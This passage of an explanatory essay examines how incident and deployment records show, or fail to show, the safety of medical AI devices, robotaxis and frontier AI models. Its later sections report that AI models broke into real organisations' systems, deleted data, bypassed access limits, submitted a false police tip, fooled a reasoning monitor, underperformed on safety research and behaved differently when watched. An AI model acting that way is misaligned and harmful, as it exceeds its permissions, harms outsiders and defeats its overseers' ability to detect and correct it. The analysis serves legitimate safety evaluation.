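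Reports rose from eight in three years (about 2.7 a year) to 100 in four years (25 a year), so the yearly number increased about ninefold. The FDA's database does not include the number of operations, so it cannot show whether the rate per operation also rose. To use invented counts, if surgeons used TruDi in 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 afterwards, both periods had two reports per 1,000 operations and the AI version was no worse. If they used it in 8,000 operations afterwards, the rate rose from 2 to 12.5 per 1,000.

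A higher rate would still not show that AI was responsible. Surgeons may have started using the system in harder cases, or other parts of the product may have changed at the same time. News of one injury can also prompt people to report others they would not have reported before. Sinus surgery injured patients long before AI, and some of the patients injured in operations with TruDi would have suffered the same injury without it.

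Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where an adverse event occurred. It also said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and the system or its AI. The first point is correct, and the FDA's definition of an adverse event supports it. On the second, the reports contain no such evidence, but they don't show that the AI was harmless either. Under-reporting affects TruDi as much as any other device, so the true number of events could be well above 100.

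The increase is a good reason to investigate. The manufacturer knows how many systems it sold and may know how many operations surgeons performed with them. An investigator could use device logs to check whether the AI feature was on and where the system placed the instrument. These data could allow a comparison of operations with and without the feature, like a comparison of employers who had switched Workday's features on or off.

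Reports of a specific failure are also stronger evidence than their number suggests. If a surgeon reports that the display showed an instrument in the wrong place, and the log confirms it, that single report can establish that the fault exists, though finding out how common it is requires a count of operations.

### A new database in 2026

In 2026 the FDA changed how it publishes reports, but not who has to file them. On 11 March it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single website meant to replace seven older databases. The FDA planned to move device reports over by the end of May and to publish new ones in real time. The changeover seems to have been gradual, since in August The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still referred to July's reports by the name of the older device database, MAUDE.

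According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for manufacturers, the launch did not change the duty to report device events. As part of the move, the FDA announced changes on 11 May to some codes companies use in electronic reports. The firm expected the new site to draw charts automatically and to offer device reports going back to 1986, whereas a MAUDE search covered only the last decade.

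A longer search period helps with old products, because a device that seemed to have no reports in MAUDE may have some from before the cut-off. Faster publication shortens the last step between an injury and public knowledge of it. Earlier in the process, there are still doctors who don't know how to report, and hospitals still have no duty to report malfunctions. Finding drift or missed diagnoses would still take active surveillance, which means searching routine patient records for harm instead of waiting for reports.

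Morgan Lewis also warned companies that easier access could lead outsiders to misinterpret the data. The firm's clients have an interest in that warning, but the TruDi figures show how such a misreading could happen. Anyone will be able to chart rising reports in seconds, but the chart still won't include the number of operations.

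## Automated driving: compulsory crash reports and known mileage

A good safety record is stronger evidence of safety for driverless taxis than for hiring tools or diagnostic software. People in or near a car crash know at once that it happened. US companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to a federal regulator, the serious ones within five days. Waymo, the largest of these companies, also publishes how many miles its cars have driven, so anyone can calculate its crashes per mile. The FDA's reports on medical devices don't allow a similar calculation because they don't include how often people used the device.

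*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled. Its mileage there grew even faster, so the crash rate per mile fell, and most of the crashes were minor. Without the mileage data, nobody could have told whether the cars were getting worse.

### Who must report, and how fast

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The order binds only the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. Some make or operate automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. Others make "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road.

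NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set these deadlines since 16 June 2025:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
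| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle | No report |

The order applies if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't leave out a crash just because its software handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice. News stories, customer complaints and lawsuits count as notice, even if the company has not verified them. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

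The 2025 amendment made the record less complete. Earlier versions covered any physical contact with a driverless car, however slight. Now, if another driver scrapes a parked robotaxi and does $800 of damage, the operator does not have to report it. A fall in reports after June 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the cars improved, although the change hardly affects counts of injuries and airbag deployments.

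The amendment also ended the duty to file a report for months without crashes. Previously, a company had to state that it had had no crashes, and NHTSA could penalise it for lying. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and consumer complaints. But in its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the agency rejected requests for independent verification, saying it would delay the reports. It also declined to collect mileage, saying the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

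### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count, with the human rate taken as exact.

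| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. Even the first row, with only three crashes, is incompatible with a car no safer than a human driver.

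Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. The advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 that caused injuries against an expected 169. These make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo, since independent researchers found that Waymo cars very rarely rear-end other vehicles.

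Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. With nearly five times as many miles, the figures are now 93%, 86% and 96%. If the early results had been due to chance, the reductions should have shrunk as the mileage grew.

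### Allowing for crashes that people don't report

Drivers often settle minor crashes without calling the police, while Waymo has to report nearly every crash. Comparing Waymo's reports directly with police records would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate from police records by 0.68, the share that is reported.

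Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The adjustment relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. But it accounts for only a small part of that advantage, and Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

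The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, avoided estimating unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised automated cars in NHTSA's database. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Only 22% passed or might have passed that test. Counting only those crashes, driverless Waymo cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. The Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often.

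Judging the descriptions was subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each. The study is useful mainly because people outside the company reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

The results for individual cities agree less well. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the IIHS study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three cities, at 90%. That gap is wide even for studies that count different crashes over different periods. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The overall advantage is therefore much better established than its size in any one city.

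Both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. If Waymo exaggerated its mileage, its crash rate would look too low, but it would have to exaggerate more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction when there was none. That would be hard to hide, since California regulators also collect data on its rides and miles.

### Empty seats, easy roads and a low bar

Empty trips bias these comparisons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel without passengers, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

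But suppose that every injury happened to someone inside a Waymo car, and that the cars were empty for half their miles. If passengers were as likely to be hurt as people in human-driven cars, the empty miles would cut the injury rate by about half, well short of 82%. Empty seats also can't explain why Waymo's cars injure so few pedestrians and cyclists, or why they have fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police.

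The Philadelphia Inquirer also points out that during the IIHS study Waymo did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The researchers left freeway crashes and miles out of the human figures too, so the comparison is fair for city streets. It provides little evidence about freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, or about snow, which Waymo's main cities hardly ever get.

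Streetsblog USA objects to the standard itself, calling the human driver a "way too low" bar. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to measure the effect of replacing current driving, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both positions are reasonable. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should compare them with the average driver they would replace, but a careful driver choosing between a robotaxi and their own car can't assume that the robotaxi is 82% safer.

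### How many miles without a death

The record provides much less evidence about deaths, because they are so rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be

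e^(−1.09 × *n* / 100,000,000)

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the probability of no deaths in *n* miles falls to 5% when *n* is about 275 million. The rule of three (3 divided by the death rate) gives the same figure. If a fleet drove 275 million miles without a death, we could therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

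A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Waymo has since driven that far by carrying paying passengers. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a total of more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the company added about 50 million in three months. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July and reached around 350 million by early December.

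However, the 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. They assumed that there were no unreported ones either, because the media would have covered a death heavily, and this is a sound argument from silence.

In January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but leaving out such crashes would bias the comparison, because the human death rate includes crashes in which a blameless driver was hit. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo had not reached either distance by early December, so this test can't yet show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

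Failing the test would not show that the cars are dangerous. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The 1.09 figure is also a rough standard for Waymo, since it includes rural roads and freeways.

Injury data can support firmer conclusions than death data, because injuries are much more common. Testimony from RAND put the US rates for 2015 at 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles, or about 70 injuries for each death. A car that causes far fewer serious injuries will probably cause fewer deaths too, unless it has some rare fault that kills people without first causing many lesser injuries.

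### Miles driven by older software

Adding up all of Waymo's miles treats them as if one driver drove them, although the company keeps changing the software. Waymo drove about four-fifths of its 271.3 million miles after the 56.7 million covered by the peer-reviewed study. In July 2026, it said it was preparing driverless service in four more cities and had begun supervised driving in a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. In August, it said it would soon begin driverless testing on Dallas freeways.

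Miles driven on old software are still evidence about new software to the extent that the two versions behave alike. Most updates probably change little, and a company that tests each release should catch the worst mistakes. But an update can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed. That fault can reach the whole fleet at once, whereas a human driver's new bad habit does not spread to thousands of other drivers overnight.

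Suppose Waymo replaced its software every three months and we counted only the latest version's 50 million miles. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Waymo would replace each version before it had driven far enough to pass Kalra and Paddock's test.

Fifty million miles is enough to judge injuries, though. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo at its usual rate would have about 34. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, it would have about 67 injury crashes, and the company or NHTSA could notice within months. The pooled record is therefore good evidence that Waymo can build a safe driver for its present cities, but the most recent injury figures are a better check on the version now in use.

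### What Cruise left out of its report

An operator can report a crash on time and still mislead the regulator about what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

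The omission mattered because the first impact was hard to avoid, while the dragging was a serious software fault. The software had failed to recognise that a person was under the car. Anyone who read only the first reports would have blamed the human driver for nearly everything. A crash count would not have revealed the problem either, because the crash counts once with or without the dragging.

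But Cruise had cameras on the car, and the crash was already news. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

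The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more. The risk of a similar loss gives other operators a strong reason to report fully, but it also makes them more tempted to play down a damaging crash. The case is some evidence that regulators can catch a false account of a crash that badly injures someone in a busy city. They are less likely to reopen a report of a minor collision at night with no witnesses.

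Earlier in 2023, Cruise had compared its first million driverless miles with a human benchmark. The benchmark, described in Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, drew on 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers. Even a flawless million miles would have been weak evidence about rare disasters, because by the rule of three it could not have ruled out a rate of one serious failure every 333,000 miles.

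### Late reports from Tesla

A crash record can also look clean because reports have not arrived yet. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which sells cars with Level 2 driver assistance, after finding that the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). The rules at the time required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the rest over time. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had since fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

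Tesla may well be right that the cause was technical. But someone who checked its record before the batch arrived would have seen too few crashes, with no way of knowing that some were missing. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter of 25 September, and in a second letter on 10 October that it was investigating whether the company had complied with the order. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether Tesla broke the rules or whether any reports are still missing.

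Even if manufacturers filed every crash report on time, the public could not calculate a crash rate for driver assistance as it can for Waymo, because NHTSA does not collect the number of miles people drive with these systems switched on. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year, but nobody can tell from that number whether the systems prevent crashes or cause them. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data will also learn of more crashes, and have to report more, than one that waits for customers to call. One company may therefore report more crashes than another only because its cars have better sensors.

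Even total mileage would not be enough for a fair comparison. People tend to switch driver assistance on where driving is easy, and they take over when something looks wrong. A low crash rate could therefore reflect easy roads or alert drivers more than good software. A driverless car's crash rate does not depend on someone behind the wheel taking over.

NHTSA says that companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa, under earlier versions of the order, and that it is working with them to correct the data.

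Other companies' driverless cars have the same gap in their records. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other operators publish little or no mileage. The IIHS wants a national requirement to report mileage, and its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system. Without mileage figures, readers can't tell whether a company with ten injury crashes drove 2 million miles, which would make its record worse than human drivers' by Waymo's benchmark, or 20 million, which would make it much better.

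## Frontier AI developers' claims from their deployment record

Serious failures are much harder to define for a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, than for a car, where crashes are easy to recognise and miles are easy to count. A frontier model may write code, give medical advice or operate other software for hours, and its worst mistake may be in a file that nobody opens again.

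However, developers such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) can search transcripts of what their models wrote and did. That could give them a fuller record than any regulator has of hiring tools or medical devices. The public sees only what developers choose to publish or, under some new laws, must report. In 2026 Anthropic searched its transcripts more widely than before and found that its models had broken into real companies' systems, in one case seven months earlier.

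### What developers claim

OpenAI made one of the earliest claims of this kind. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger and larger versions over nine months, and when it published the full model that November, it reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had watched public forums for signs of misuse, and outside researchers had tested how convincing people found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model. The company admitted that it could not know of every threat. Its finding was decent evidence that open abuse was not widespread, but weak evidence that covert abuse was not happening, because someone quietly generating propaganda would have had no reason to mention it on a forum.

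Anthropic's recent claims concern harm that is harder to see. It publishes reports on sabotage risk, which it defines as "risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", as quoted by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide backdoors in code, poison its successors' training data or distort decisions inside a major government.

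The first argument in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, concerns what to expect of the model before testing it, and its first item is "Experience with prior models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, has the same item in the same place. Anthropic combines this experience with other evidence: what its training rewards, how hard researchers have found it to produce a subtly misaligned model on purpose, what pre-release tests found, and why the model probably could not have undermined those tests. The rest of the case would remain even if past experience turned out to be worthless as evidence.

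Anthropic had relied even less on the deployment record in its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence from after the model's release because it wanted an argument it could reuse for later models with similar abilities and risks. According to METR (2025), the company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

METR reviewed unredacted versions of both cases. For the pilot, it also obtained nonpublic evidence, and Anthropic revised its report several times during the review. For Opus 4.6, METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Such outside review makes it less likely that a company has left out damaging information it knows about, but METR could not review incidents that Anthropic had not found.

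Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it supplied to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, and published rates of unwanted behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests), reports the results of automated monitoring. The model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and was clearly dishonest or transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

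A rate is much more useful than a statement that nothing serious has happened, because readers can multiply it by the amount of use. In 100 million completions, those limits would allow up to 10,000 circumvented restrictions and 200 unauthorised data transfers. But the rates include only what the monitors flagged. If the monitors catch half of all cases, the true limits are twice as high, and if a model can deceive the monitors, the figure for deception may be far too low.

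### Why uneventful use is some evidence

Developers have a good argument for taking uneventful use seriously as evidence of safety. Suppose a model exposes somebody's private data in one conversation out of 100,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 1,000 exposures a day. Even if each had only the 1 in 444 chance of publicity from the earlier illustration, at least one would almost certainly become public within a week.

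More people also watch for problems in chatbots than in hiring software. Security researchers and journalists try to make chatbots misbehave, and users quickly post strange answers online. The developer can add automated monitoring, which doesn't depend on complaints.

Successive models also often resemble each other, so the record of earlier models can be some evidence about a new one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes two internal models that Anthropic covered in its August 2026 assessment. One was broadly similar to Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, and the other was only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5. If years of use had revealed no backdoors in the code of a dozen similar models, that record should count somewhat in favor of the thirteenth.

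The argument works well for failures that are frequent and easy to see. If a popular chatbot insulted one user in a thousand, the public would hear about it. The argument works badly for sabotage, because a programmer who receives working code with a well-hidden backdoor can't tell that there is anything to complain about. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has the same problem.

### Break-ins that the first search missed

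On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left them connected.

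In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most people get Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

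In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company's first search, which used an AI agent, had missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR.

In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic did not know this when it published its sabotage report on the model in February. The model's record was clean then only because nobody had searched the right transcripts. Knowing about the attack might not have changed the report's conclusion, since the model was trying to finish its exercise and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what it had done.

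Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as bad or worse. This is far better evidence than a lack of complaints, because Anthropic looked for incidents and could test its method against known ones. But the test was small, since a method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The four were also similar, as they all came from hacking exercises built by the same company. The first scan might have missed a model that deliberately wrote weak code without going online.

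Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A developer's first account of a detected incident can also be too reassuring. In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so much on what Claude said it believed.

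Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

- New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.
- The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, against use in cyberattacks would have blocked all three.
- The classifiers that block dangerous actions when Claude works unsupervised in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.
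- New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards caught all but the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was a simulation.

The last result is the most troubling, because the fault that led the model to attack real systems also hid the attack from the monitor. If the same fault can cause misbehaviour and hide it, a low rate of alarms doesn't show that misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic also ran these tests on incidents it already knew about, so its monitors may do worse on a fault nobody has seen before. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly failed to detect a model that was doing worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

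### From hacking exercises to ordinary use

We can't infer from these incidents how often Claude harms people in ordinary use. The three that Anthropic disclosed in July came from six of the 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate was much higher when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

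The two rates can't be compared directly. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, while in the 141,006 runs Claude could have obtained it. Those runs also involved many models besides Mythos 5. A low rate per run may only mean that the model had an opportunity in few runs.

In both cases, people had instructed the model to hack something and had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic therefore considers the misbehaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", and adds that its products have safeguards that the tests lacked. That is plausible, but the search of 481 million transcripts is a weak test of it. The sources Anthropic names are mainly safety tests, training environments and the logs of subagents (copies of a model that work on parts of a task), not customers' conversations.

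Ranking developers by how many incidents they have disclosed would also be a mistake. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September. A developer that has disclosed none may have better models or may have read fewer transcripts.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude took without being instructed to hack. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world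 impact".

Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared, so readers could not work out how common the behaviour was. Anthropic had also only begun to scan a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts and its own internal use of Claude.

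One of the forms, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled it in to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records.

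Detection failed at the first stage, noticing, at both the police and Anthropic. The spam filter saved a detective from wasting time on the tip, but it also kept detectives from reading it and wondering who had sent it. Anthropic had a full transcript of the episode, but its review began in July with hacking exercises and reached other kinds of test only later. Once someone at Anthropic had read the transcript, the remaining stages were easy. Nobody had to work out which system was responsible, and the company told the police and then the public, though some of the 81 days may have passed between finding the tip and reporting it.

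Without Anthropic's search, the tip would almost certainly have stayed in the spam records. The model had posed as someone with knowledge of the case, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), so a detective who read the tip would have had little reason to suspect an AI company. But outsiders do sometimes notice. Rijo reports that the operator of da.gd, one of the link-shortening services, contacted Anthropic.

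The lack of a complaint from Philadelphia was reasonable evidence that the tip had done no great harm, since a false lead that took up weeks of detectives' time might well have led to questions, but it was no evidence that Claude refrains from inventing tips. A developer that cites a lack of complaints has to say whether it means that its model has done no great harm or that its model refrains from such behavior, because the next invented tip may get past the filter.

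Haiku 4.5's task was closer to ordinary use than a hacking exercise is, since customers also let AI agents fill in forms on websites. The case therefore weakens the view that such behaviour is confined to hacking exercises. But it involved a single form and no known victim, so it can't show how often customers' agents do the same or whether it harms anyone.

### Catastrophes that would not have happened yet

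Even with better monitoring, the deployment record could fail to show that models are dangerous, because the disasters that worry people most are so rare that probably none would have happened yet.

Suppose that a dangerous generation of models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which adds up to 18% over ten years, and a safe one has a 0.01% chance each year. After three years without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio in favour of the models being safe is only 1.06, which raises an even prior to 51.5%. It would take about 115 years to reach a ratio of 10. The detection probability is low here because a dangerous system will probably not have done anything detectable yet. The reason was different in Philadelphia, since everyone would certainly notice a catastrophe.

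More users don't necessarily shorten the wait. They would if each conversation carried its own small risk of catastrophe, as each mile driven carries a small risk of a fatal crash. But several of the routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's sabotage reports require special circumstances, such as a model that runs inside an AI company without supervision or advises senior officials. For those routes, the relevant exposure is the number of times a model had such an opportunity, and conversations about recipes and homework don't add to it. If developers are only now beginning to give models that kind of access, the relevant record is short.

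### New models with borrowed records

Each new model also has to build its own record. Waymo has the same problem when it updates its software, but a new frontier model can differ from the last one in which tasks it can do as well as how well it does them. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as a "capability jump". If a model never broke into a bank's computers because it wasn't able to, its record doesn't show that a successor with that ability would refrain from doing so.

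Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of differing from the old one in some important way, and a 20% chance of being unsafe if it does. The risk from that possibility is 2%, whether the old model had a million uses or a trillion.

Anthropic's own comparisons suggest that models differ enough for one model's record to be a poor guide to another's behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its models over time, but described Mythos 5 as an apparent outlier on tests of this and related behaviour. Anyone relying on the record of earlier models would have expected too little trouble from Mythos 5, whose own record may lead people to expect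 too much from its successors.

In its pilot report, Anthropic dealt with this by stating the conditions under which its argument would cover a later model. It found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them but did not extend this finding to Claude Sonnet 4.5. With such conditions, a developer has to check for similarity instead of assuming it. But the conditions can cover only differences that somebody knows how to measure. Anthropic had never tested the combination that set off the 2026 incidents, an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

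### Models that can tell when someone is watching

The rule of three assumes that the observed cases are a fair sample of all cases. That assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched or tested. Suppose it misbehaves in one out of 1,000 tasks when it detects no observation, and never otherwise. Reviewers could read transcripts of 100 million observed tasks and find no misbehavior. The rule would then give an upper bound of 3 in 100 million, but the true rate in unobserved tasks would be more than 30,000 times as high.

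Some evidence suggests that observation affects how models behave. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also devotes part of its report on Opus 4.6 to whether the model could tell it was being tested and how realistic the tests were.

The bias can also make a model look less safe than it is. In the simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation, so they might behave better in the real world than these tests suggest. But they might also mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the results, and says that nobody yet knows how to build tests that are representative of a model's behaviour in deployment.

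Records of real use have an advantage over tests because customers' requests give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and a developer can check a random sample of transcripts without warning the model. If a model behaves well because it always expects to be checked, that also protects customers, at least while the expectation lasts. But it would be risky to assume that the same model will behave well when it can tell that nobody is checking.

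### Near misses and the Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report on how NASA had judged the risk. He found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

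The shuttle flew successfully 24 times before the disaster. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right. The likelihood ratio in favour of the managers was therefore about 1.27, which would have made someone who gave the two figures equal odds 56% confident in the managers' figure. Over the whole programme, two of 135 flights ended in the loss of a shuttle, or about one in 68.

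NASA had evidence beyond its count of successful flights. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The rings were not designed to erode. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that unexpected erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and that nobody understood it well enough to predict how deep it would go next time. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next".

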